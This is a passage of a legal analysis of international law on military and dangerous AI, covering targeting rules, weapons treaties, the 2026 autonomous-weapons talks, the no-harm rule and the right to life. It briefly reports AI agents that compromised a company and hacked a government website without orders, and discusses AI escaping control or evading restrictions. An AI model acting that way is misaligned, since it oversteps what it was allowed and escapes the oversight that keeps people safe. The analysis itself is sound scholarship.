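Forces can still use a weapon unlawfully after it has passed its review. The rule of distinction allows them to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must assume they are.

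A program that is right about 99 per cent of the time can still leave a great deal of doubt about whether a person it flags is a fighter. Suppose a city has a million adults, of whom 5,000 are fighters, and a program finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 4,500 fighters and 9,950 civilians, so more than two-thirds of the people it flags will be civilians. A commander who knew only the program's overall accuracy would badly misjudge what a flag meant, and could not lawfully attack people on that basis.

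A target's legal status can also change between the weapon's activation and its impact. A civilian bus is a military objective while it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to civilian use. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and ban their use against people. A fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection at once, and the weapon would have to detect that change.

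Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the military advantage of destroying it depends on the commander's plan, which may have changed since the data was last updated. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) accepts that commanders may use such systems, but holds that the output must not replace human judgement in decisions that the law requires. A commander who sets an acceptable number of civilian deaths for a category of targets and leaves a machine to apply it has hardly weighed each attack, since six deaths might be defensible if the target is a general at his headquarters but indefensible if it is a junior clerk at home.

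### Feasible precautions

Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are lawful. *AI in Weapons Systems* (Breeze, 2023) describes this duty as customary law. Precautions are feasible if they are practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances, so commanders are judged by the information reasonably available at the time.

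In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Sari (2026) divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the particular person or object. With a decision-support system, people can in principle do all four before they approve a strike. With an autonomous weapon, the particular target may emerge only after activation, and Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty to verify when the weapon is activated.

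This does not make every autonomous weapon unlawful. A commander has little to verify when a system shoots down missiles approaching a warship on the open sea, but a great deal when a system searches a province for lorries all day. In the second case, the commander would have to either rely on the machine for that verification or limit the area, the time and the kinds of target.

Speed limits what a human check can achieve. The US military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. One team checking that list without a break would have had less than a minute and a half for each target, and ten teams would have had about 14 minutes. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) examines the bombing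 of an Iranian school under the duty to verify targets. In a planned campaign against fixed sites, an army sets its own pace and could usually strike more slowly or employ more analysts, which weakens any argument that the duty required nothing more at such speed.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An operator cannot do so after jamming has cut the link to a drone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that existing law fails in such cases because liability depends on what operators did before launch, and they never saw the actual target. The paper cites attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia.

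That argument is stronger for criminal trials, which need a guilty individual, than for claims against states. Sending a weapon that nobody can recall into a town full of civilians is itself a decision that a court can judge. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, similarly says in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains responsible for ensuring that the use of force is lawful.

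### Biological and chemical weapons designed with AI

A state that used AI to design a pathogen as a weapon would break a separate group of rules, which apply in both peace and war. ASIL (2025), from the American Society of International Law, lists the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the existing law that applies to autonomous weapons. These treaties also apply when a state uses AI to design such weapons, because they ban the weapons however they are made.

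Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a state can breach it long before anyone releases a weapon. Article IV also requires each state to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" these activities within its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Passing a law against bioweapons without enforcing it would not satisfy Article IV. But the Convention has no inspectorate, and each state decides which measures are necessary.

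It is hard to say when development begins, and the Convention does not mention data or software. A ministry that generated the genome of a deadlier virus and booked a laboratory to make it would clearly be developing a weapon. If the ministry only stored the sequence, a breach would be more doubtful, since it could say that it needed the sequence to prepare a vaccine. The test of types and quantities is easier to apply to stocks of anthrax than to a file, so a claimant would have to look for other evidence of purpose, such as instructions to the AI model to find variants that existing vaccines would not stop.

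The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 can cover newly designed molecules, even if they appear on no official list. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps amounts consistent with that purpose. In 2022, researchers at an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, reported that a drug-discovery model they had set to look for toxicity proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. A state that made such a molecule as a weapon would breach Article I. Under Article VII, a state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids to states, pass criminal laws against it and apply those laws to its nationals abroad. However, the treaty's inspectors visit chemical plants and would probably find little to examine in a data centre.

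Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds all UN members, including the few that have stayed outside the two conventions. States must not support any private group that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, must enforce effective laws against such attempts, and must control related materials. Those materials include technology that could help to design a weapon, but only if an international arrangement or a national control list already covers it. The duty to control exports of a biological design model may therefore depend on whether such an arrangement or list covers the model.

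Suppose one state's army uses a protein-design model on servers in a second state to develop a toxin. The first state breaches Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. The second state must act under Article IV because part of the work is taking place on its territory. If it knowingly lets the work continue, it may also breach the Convention's ban on assistance. A third state, where a company trained and published the model years earlier, probably has no duty under Article IV unless it kept some control over how people use the model.

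### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need their own treaty. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that the United States and Russia are among those that say existing law is enough. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that these weapons could reduce harm, according to the United Nations transcript. Existing law does apply, but it does not settle how reliable a weapon must be or how much human control it needs. Each government therefore answers these questions itself, often in a secret review.

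Supporters of a treaty point to current wars. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to UN figures cited in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). That figure covers all drone strikes, so it is weak evidence of how often a machine chose the victim.

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of governmental experts adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument. According to EJIL: Talk!, the elements' definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating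 the system". The group's chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it to do. A drone with an autonomous mode would apparently qualify even if its makers expected an operator to approve every shot.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the elements affirm the need for human control and judgement to comply with international law, and restrict systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version does not mention design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it covers only the law of armed conflict instead of all international law. IANS reports that it also does not require humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Articles 36 and 57 remain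 in force, but the deletions leave claimants without agreed wording that would have made both more concrete.

The elements are not binding, but a claimant could cite them as evidence of how the United States and Russia understand existing law on human control, because both joined the consensus. A respondent would cite Türkiye's statement, in the United Nations transcript, that the references to control and judgement create no new standard and do not require constant human control.

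In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it and nine states abstained, according to The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*. The vote does not oblige any state to negotiate, and a single objection could block a proposal at the treaty's review conference in November.

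Nearly 100 countries pressed for binding rules at that conference. The United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to KPBS. Brazil, Austria and five other states wanted formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that their proposal did not win consensus. Early on 21 November the delegates agreed that the experts would spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding, according to Anews, a Turkish news channel. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak.

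According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, as states did for landmines, but a treaty made without the main military powers would not bind them.

Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out decision-support systems, because a person approves each of their proposals. The UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI more broadly in June 2026, but GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) expects that common rules will be difficult because the great powers are reluctant. For now, much depends on national policy. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. President Trump ordered an update in June, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS.

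### Pledges on nuclear launch

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined either statement, and as of December 2026 no treaty contains such a promise.

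France's binding promise on nuclear tests was a specific commitment to the whole world, whereas the American review describes a policy that a later government may change. The American statements predate President Trump's administration, so an adviser would want a new statement from it before relying on them. Congress also made human control of launch national policy in its defence act for 2025, but the act is domestic law.

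The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI early-warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still make that decision, which would satisfy the statement. The 2022 American wording is better on this point because it also covers actions that inform the decision.

### Mass death within the rules

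The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply only to attacks in an armed conflict. In peacetime, they do not cover police who use armed drones against a crowd or an AI agent that shuts down a country's hospitals. Weapons reviews and the bans on biological and chemical weapons do apply in peacetime, but neither would help much with an agent that nobody built as a weapon. States must also ensure that others respect the law of armed conflict, but this duty does not extend that law's rules on attack to peacetime.

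In a war, the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately and does not limit total civilian deaths. Suppose an air force carries out 5,000 attacks, expecting each to kill four civilians, and every target is valuable enough to justify those deaths. The air force expects to kill 20,000 civilians in total, yet it may not have broken any rule on attack. AI makes attacks on this scale easier because an army can find more targets than its staff could find alone. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025.

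In a 1996 advisory opinion, the ICJ said that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. But it could not conclude whether their use would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when the survival of a state was at stake. A leader could personally order such a launch without breaking any pledge on human control.

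## Harm that crosses borders without anyone intending it

If a government's AI agent shut down a neighbouring state's hospitals in peacetime without anyone intending it, the neighbour's best claim would rest on the no-harm rule. Under this rule of customary international law, a state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to other states from activities under its jurisdiction or control. The claimant would not have to prove intent. Neither the Genocide Convention nor the rules on attacks would help in this case. But the no-harm rule grew out of disputes about smoke, naval mines and river pollution, and states disagree about how far it extends to software.

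### From a smelter to a pulp mill

In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, the United States complained that sulphur fumes from a private Canadian smelter were damaging crops and trees in Washington State. The arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of "serious consequence" and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The International Court of Justice still quotes this passage. The arbitrators let the smelter keep running but limited its emissions. Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for earlier damage, which makes this famous award a weaker precedent.

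*Corfu Channel* extended the idea well beyond pollution in 1949. The court based Albania's duty to warn of the mines partly on the general principle that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The presence of a danger on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of it, so a government would not automatically be responsible for an AI agent that ran unnoticed in a private data centre.

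In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina objected to two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. It also held that due diligence requires a state to assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border. The court found that Uruguay had breached its obligations by authorising the mills without first informing the two countries' joint river commission. But Argentina could not prove harmful pollution, and the one mill that Uruguay had allowed to open continued to operate.

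The International Law Commission had by then written its own version of the rule in its articles on preventing transboundary harm. It completed them in 2001, the same year as the separate Articles on State Responsibility. They cover lawful activities that risk significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences". The state of origin must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. Harm includes death and other harm to people, as well as harm to property and the environment. The articles are not a treaty, but courts cite them and parts of them reflect customary international law.

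### The climate opinion of 2025

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice unanimously answered the UN General Assembly's request for an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The opinion is not binding, but it is the court's fullest account of the no-harm rule. The court applied the rule to the climate system, which every state affects, and rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct harm from one country to another, such as fumes from an identifiable smelter.

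A state therefore cannot excuse itself by arguing that its own contribution was small. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, considers this "drop in the ocean" argument no longer tenable. This could matter if several governments raced to deploy unsafe AI systems that were dangerous mainly in combination, such as trading agents or automated cyber defences that react to one another. Each government would have to assess how its own system might interact with the others.

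The court said that judges must determine objectively what due diligence requires. Several factors set the level of care:

- the probability of the harm and its severity, taken together
- what science can show about the risk, including information that the state ought to have looked for
- the technology available to reduce the risk, and what it costs
- international rules and standards, even ones that are not binding
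- the state's own capabilities, so that a rich state with strong institutions must do more than a poor one.

Most of these factors would weigh heavily against a leading AI power. It employs or regulates many of the people who understand the systems, it can afford testing, and it could hardly claim that it lacked access to the relevant research. A small country that rents a foreign model for its tax office would bear much less responsibility.

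For climate change, the International Court of Justice called the due diligence standard "stringent" and required heightened vigilance. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, points out that the court did not explain what a stringent standard requires beyond a lower one. Penelope Ridings leads the Commission's current work on due diligence, so clarifying this is partly her responsibility. The stringent standard may not apply to AI, because the judges relied on a risk that science had "indisputably established", and experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The more general statement, that more probable and more serious harm demands greater care, is not specific to climate change.

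The opinion also helps clarify when a state breaches the no-harm rule. The court's earlier environmental judgments seemed to require actual harm, in line with the general rule on duties to prevent an event. According to Brunnée, the court has now made clear that failing to take appropriate action can be wrongful even if no harm follows. A claimant needs to prove harm only if it wants compensation. The opinion is compatible with the general rule if the no-harm rule is a duty to take precautions against a risk, because a state breaches such a duty as soon as it fails to take them. Another state could then complain about a dangerous AI system before any accident.

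### What a state running a dangerous system would have to do

No court has applied these duties to AI. Take a government that plans to let an AI system run a virus laboratory, where it would design experiments, order materials and operate the equipment with little supervision. If the 2001 articles and the climate opinion apply, the government would have to take roughly these steps:

1. *Assess the risk before starting.* Each state decides what its assessment contains, but the contents must suit the size and nature of the danger. Here the assessors would test what the system does with a faulty instruction or a lost connection, and whether it can get round its restrictions. They would also estimate how far an escaped virus might travel.
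2. *Require authorisation.* The state must approve the activity in advance and approve any major change to it. A new version of the model, or permission to order genetic material without a human signature, would presumably count as a major change. If the laboratory breaks the conditions, the state must withdraw approval where appropriate.
3. *Monitor the system.* The court requires vigilance in enforcing the rules against public and private operators alike. For this laboratory, that would mean logs that someone actually reads, and staff with the authority and the means to stop the system.
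4. *Notify the states at risk.* Under the 2001 articles, the government sends them its technical information and waits up to six months for a reply before it decides on authorisation.
5. *Consult them in good faith.* The aim is to agree on preventive measures. But the other states have no veto, as Dasgupta and Gupta (2025), in *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space*, explain.
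6. *Warn them at once in an emergency.* If a virus escapes, the government must tell them without delay and share what it knows.

Notification would be the hardest duty to apply. A state planning a factory can usually tell which neighbours lie downwind, but a pandemic or a general AI agent with internet access could reach any country. The climate opinion requires notification only where it is needed to work out how to prevent the harm, and it does not prescribe a waiting period. The 2001 articles also let a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets. A defence ministry would rely on this exception, but the state would still have to co-operate in good faith and provide as much information as it could. It might describe its containment measures and emergency plan without disclosing the model.

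### A likely small harm and an unlikely vast one

Suppose the same government also uses an AI program to control a dam just upstream of the border. The figures below are invented.

| | Dam program | Virus laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident each year | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths abroad if it happens | 2 | 5 million |
| Expected deaths abroad each year | 1 | 500 |

The expected deaths are the chance of an accident multiplied by the deaths it would cause. An accident at the laboratory is 5,000 times less likely than one at the dam, but its expected deaths are 500 times higher. The court did not tell states to multiply, and judges would probably not calculate it this way, but they would reach a similar ranking because the court combines probability with severity. The 2001 articles expressly count a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk, so the government could not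 dismiss an accident at the laboratory as too unlikely to matter.

At the dam, due diligence might require better sensors, a human operator at night and a flood siren downstream. It would require far more at the laboratory. A containment system that cut the chance of an accident to 1 in 100,000 would reduce expected deaths by 450 a year, which could justify spending that would be far too high for the dam. If no measure made the laboratory acceptably safe, the state might be able to satisfy the duty only by refusing authorisation. No court has required this, and the 2001 articles generally rest on the assumption that a useful activity can continue with precautions.

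The figure of 1 in 10,000 is the weak point in the comparison, because nobody has a record for laboratories run by AI like the long records engineers have of dam failures. If the estimate were a hundred times too high, the expected toll would still be five deaths a year, five times the dam's. But anyone can get an alarming result by multiplying an invented probability by the world's population. The court's test helps because a state falls short if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the science is uncertain. A claimant would need evidence such as failed safety tests or near misses at similar laboratories.

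### Whether the rule reaches software

An escaped virus and a flood both clearly satisfy the requirement of physical consequences in the 2001 articles. The agent that shuts down foreign hospitals is harder to classify, because the deaths are physical but only data crossed the border. A claimant would argue that stopping a ventilator is a physical consequence of running the agent, while a respondent would argue that the Commission meant a physical link between the activity and the damage, such as smoke or water. On either reading, a banking collapse caused by trading software would probably fall outside the articles, because the Commission added the requirement partly to exclude harm from monetary and economic policies.

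Customary law may go further than the articles. Ridings recalls in *La diligence due en droit international* that the first expert in charge of the project, Robert Quentin-Baxter, intended to cover all activities on a state's territory that cause harm. The Commission chose to confine the project to the physical environment, but that choice does not show that states are free to cause other kinds of harm. Ridings also briefly mentions the development of AI as a field where due diligence is relevant.

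The *Corfu Channel* wording supports a general rule, and courts have used due diligence to judge how states protect embassies and foreigners. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (Oyarzábal, 2026) reports that several states argued during the climate proceedings that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm. It would also be odd if a state had to prevent a flood from its own dam but not a flood its AI agent caused by opening the gates of a dam in a neighbouring state. The reasoning in *Oil Platforms* supports the same conclusion.

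However, the court's judgments on preventing cross-border harm mostly concern the environment, and the climate opinion dealt only with the environment. State practice in cyberspace is a more serious obstacle. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, but called this a voluntary norm. According to UNIDIR, a 2021 report treats a state as having knowledge if it is aware of the activity or has received notice in good faith, and does not require states to monitor all activity on their networks.

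The Netherlands and Japan regard due diligence in cyberspace as binding, and the African Union took a similar view in a 2024 common position. The United Kingdom, New Zealand and Israel have said that state practice does not yet establish such a rule, and the United States has taken much the same position. Digital Watch reports that as a five-year round of UN cyber talks was ending, the European Union, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed that the draft text did not adequately reflect discussions of due diligence. A respondent would argue that governments do not write voluntary norms about things they already have to do, but states may also adopt a norm because they cannot agree on whether a binding rule exists.

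The cyber norm does not fit runaway AI well because it concerns people or states who use computers to commit wrongful acts. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) describes several intrusions that nobody ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that makes AI tools, and another OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. The article also considers what would follow if a state's defensive AI did something similar to another state without its operators' knowledge. The no-harm rule suits that case better, since it applies to dangerous activities that are lawful in themselves. Because of these incidents, it would also be hard for a ministry to claim after 2026 that an agent going beyond its task was unforeseeable.

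Oyarzábal, who sits on the Commission, warns against simply copying environmental rules into general law. The International Law Association, a body of scholars and practitioners, ended its study of due diligence because it could not find a workable method that covered every field. Oyarzábal suggests treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the environmental rules, which include impact assessments and a threshold of significant harm, as one elaboration of it. On that view, a state with a dangerous AI system would owe the basic duty of care, but a claimant would have to find another legal basis for some of the six steps.

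The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme in 2025 and debated Ridings's first report in July 2026. Its online guide to the topic lists no drafting committee reports, so claimants have no draft rule to cite. For now, the argument for applying the no-harm rule seems strong for deaths and destruction caused through software but is much weaker for lost data or money. Catastrophic harm falls in the first category, so the doubts about data and money matter less here.

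### Harm to the global commons

The court's rule covers the environment of areas beyond national control, such as the high seas, which the 2001 articles leave out. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) tries to set out the details for the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. The resolution would require states to notify every other state of a risk and would allow any state to complain of a breach, but the Institute is an association of scholars and cannot make law.

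The resolution would cover an AI system's botched attempt to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere over the ocean, but not a program that crippled the internet, although some writers count the internet and software code as commons. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons* (Brunnée and Schrijver, 2023) limits the Institute's work to the natural environment, and finds little concrete state practice even there. A state that lost its communications would have to claim for the harm it suffered itself, rather than for harm to a commons.

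### Paying for harm without fault

If a state's virus laboratory has an accident despite every reasonable precaution and a million people die abroad, the victims' governments could demand compensation only under a rule of liability without fault. Such a rule makes whoever created the danger pay, even if they did nothing wrong. The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators imposed something close to this when they ordered payment for future damage even if the smelter kept to its emission limits. But their authority came from an agreement between the two governments in the dispute, and their order did not create a general rule.

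The clearest example is the Space Liability Convention of 1972. A state that launches an object into space, or from whose territory someone else launches it, is absolutely liable for damage that the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim has to show the damage and its cause, but not that the state was careless. The Convention requires fault for damage in space, where both sides have accepted the danger.

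In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the search and clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability. Dasgupta and Gupta note that Canada had relied both on the Convention and on a general duty to prevent and reduce harmful consequences, so the payment does not show which argument persuaded Moscow. Still, Canada recovered money without a trial about how carefully Soviet engineers had designed the satellite.

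For other dangerous activities, states have only non-binding guidance. In 2001 the United Nations General Assembly asked the Commission to resume its work on liability once it had dealt with prevention, and the Commission finished a set of principles on the allocation of loss in 2006. Under these principles, states should ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims of cross-border harm. They should normally make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. If that money runs out, the state should ensure that more is available. These principles, too, apply only to harm caused through an activity's physical consequences.

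Nothing similar exists for AI, largely because a state usually has to agree to this kind of liability first. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice declined to address harm from lawful acts and observed that states have not accepted the "polluter pays" principle as applying directly between them unless a treaty provides for it. The governments with the most advanced AI would expect to be the ones paying, so they have little reason to agree to such liability. Even Chernobyl did not lead states to accept it for nuclear power. No state brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union for the fallout, and the main nuclear liability treaties place liability on the plant's operator, often up to a fixed limit.

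Satellites were also an easier subject for a treaty than AI, because few states could launch one in 1972, each launch was hard to hide, and investigators could often trace wreckage on the ground to its owner. An AI system may combine one country's model with another's servers and a third's instructions, and anyone who obtains a copy can alter it. A treaty could avoid part of this problem by covering only systems that governments run and enter in a register, as they do with space objects. It would still need a fund financed in advance, because a government whose system had killed millions might no longer exist or might be unable to pay.

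## The right to life and the risk of human extinction

The no-harm rule protects other states, but a dangerous AI system may first kill people in the state that runs or licenses it. People in that state have to rely on human rights treaties for protection. The main global treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which more than 170 states have joined, including the United States and Russia. China has signed it but not ratified it. Article 6 forbids a state to take life arbitrarily and requires it to protect life by law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that this positive duty to protect life already obliges states to regulate AI, because AI might cause human extinction.

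### What the duty to protect life requires

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts that monitors the Covenant, explained Article 6 at length in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*. The comment does not bind states, but the ICJ has said it gives great weight to the Committee's interpretations. Under the comment, states must use due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. They need only take reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden on them. A state can breach Article 6 even if nobody dies.

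If a government licenses a company to run a powerful AI agent with internet access, the Committee would expect a law covering such systems, continuous supervision of the company and a disaster plan. The disasters it says to plan for include radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks" that disrupt essential services. It also requires an investigation when potentially lethal force creates a serious risk of death but nobody dies. This requirement plainly covers an armed police drone that fires at a crowd and misses, but it may not cover an AI agent that almost shuts down a hospital.

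A government that runs the agent itself must also obey the ban on arbitrary killing. The Committee counts foreseeable and preventable deaths as well as intentional ones, so a government cannot defend itself merely by showing that nobody meant the agent to kill. It also considers that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons unless their use would clearly comply with Article 6. In war, however, killing that complies with the law of armed conflict is generally not arbitrary, so Article 6 adds little to the rules on attack.

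The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, has developed two relevant tests. The first comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case in which a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. Under this test, a state breaches the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person and did not take reasonable steps within their powers. The family lost because the police never had enough reason to think the teacher would kill.

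Under *Osman*, if engineers reported that an AI agent had broken into a city's waterworks and was changing the chlorine dose, the government that licensed the agent would have to get it disconnected and tell residents not to drink the water. A general warning that such agents might one day attack people would not trigger this duty.

The other test applies to dangerous activities and takes effect much earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at an Istanbul rubbish tip and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities two years before, but nobody had installed a system to draw off the gas or told the residents about the danger. The court held that Turkey had breached the right to life. It requires states to regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and to make the people in charge take practical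 measures to protect the public.

For the licensed agent, that would mean safety conditions in the licence, inspections, a tested shutdown procedure, and honest information for the public. The European Court has not yet decided whether running an AI system is a dangerous activity. Running a virus laboratory under AI control would almost certainly qualify, but a company training a language model could more plausibly argue that its work does not.

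### The argument for a duty to regulate extinction risk

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should not wait for proof before acting against a grave danger. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states must not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Druzin and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

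1. *The danger.* Many AI experts think that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Others disagree, and nobody can establish the probability.
2. *Precaution as law.* The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. It began with the environment but has spread to public health, chemicals and biotechnology.
3. *Precaution as a duty.* Where the harm may be irreversible, the principle requires states to act and does not merely excuse them if they do.
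4. *The right to life.* States must protect people from threats to life whatever the source, including companies, natural disasters and an AI system that nobody controls.
5. *The link.* Human rights bodies already read precaution into the right to life, so a state must respond to a grave threat even while scientists disagree about it.
6. *The conclusion.* States must therefore assess the risk of extinction from AI and regulate whoever creates it, whether a company or a public agency.

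The right to life and the precautionary principle make up for each other's weaknesses. Courts and committees already apply the right to life as a binding duty, but it normally requires a foreseeable threat. The precautionary principle reduces the evidence a claimant needs, but it is often hard to find a court with jurisdiction to apply it.

The link in step 5 is looser than it appears. The Human Rights Committee tells states to pay "due regard to the precautionary approach", but only in a paragraph on the environment and climate change. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that states must follow the precautionary principle to protect life, again where serious environmental damage is possible. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court relied on precaution in ruling against Romania for not properly assessing the risks of an industrial site, but it found a violation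 of the right to private and family life.

Druzin and colleagues extend these authorities to AI by arguing that courts should interpret the right to life so that it protects people in practice. They quote Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of the general comment and told the Committee that states must deal with the causes of a violation because the last minute is too late. It would be odd to require precaution against river pollution but not against a technology that could kill far more people. However, no human rights body has extended the right to life to AI in this way.

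In Völkerrechtsblog's *The “Responsibility to and for Progress” in International Law*, Martin Schwamborn of the University of Cologne reaches a similar result by another route, deriving a responsibility to regulate new technology from human rights and from the UN Charter's provisions on economic and social progress. Schwamborn also recalls that states are usually free to develop even high-risk technology unless international law restricts them, a starting point the ICJ applied to nuclear weapons in 1996. A claimant therefore has to prove that such a restriction exists.

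### The disputed status of precaution

Step 2 is the weakest, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the authority against it in their footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend towards making it customary law. The scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applies only to the environment.

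Druzin and colleagues answer that treaties on chemicals and biotechnology use precaution to protect human health, and that trade law allows provisional restrictions on food when the evidence is insufficient. But those rules bind only the parties to specific treaties on specific subjects, so they are weak support for a general principle that covers software.

A claimant could probably do without step 2, which would make the argument less ambitious and easier to defend. The seabed chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence, which it said applies where the evidence is insufficient but there are plausible indications of risk. In its climate opinion, the ICJ similarly used precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules. If due diligence under the right to life works in the same way, a state must respond to credible warnings about an AI system even if precaution is not a separate principle.

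The law is also unsettled on whether precaution requires states to act or only permits them to. The international lawyer James Crawford understood precaution as a principle that can justify regulating uncertain risks. Trade judges have likewise held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. Those rulings would help a state defend AI import restrictions against a trade complaint, but they do not oblige any state to impose them. The seabed chamber's opinion is better authority for a claimant, because the chamber said that due diligence requires states to take all appropriate measures.

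Druzin and colleagues would go further and make AI developers prove that their products are safe before selling them, since developers hold most of the information. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ refused to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach.

### Distant dangers and unnamed victims

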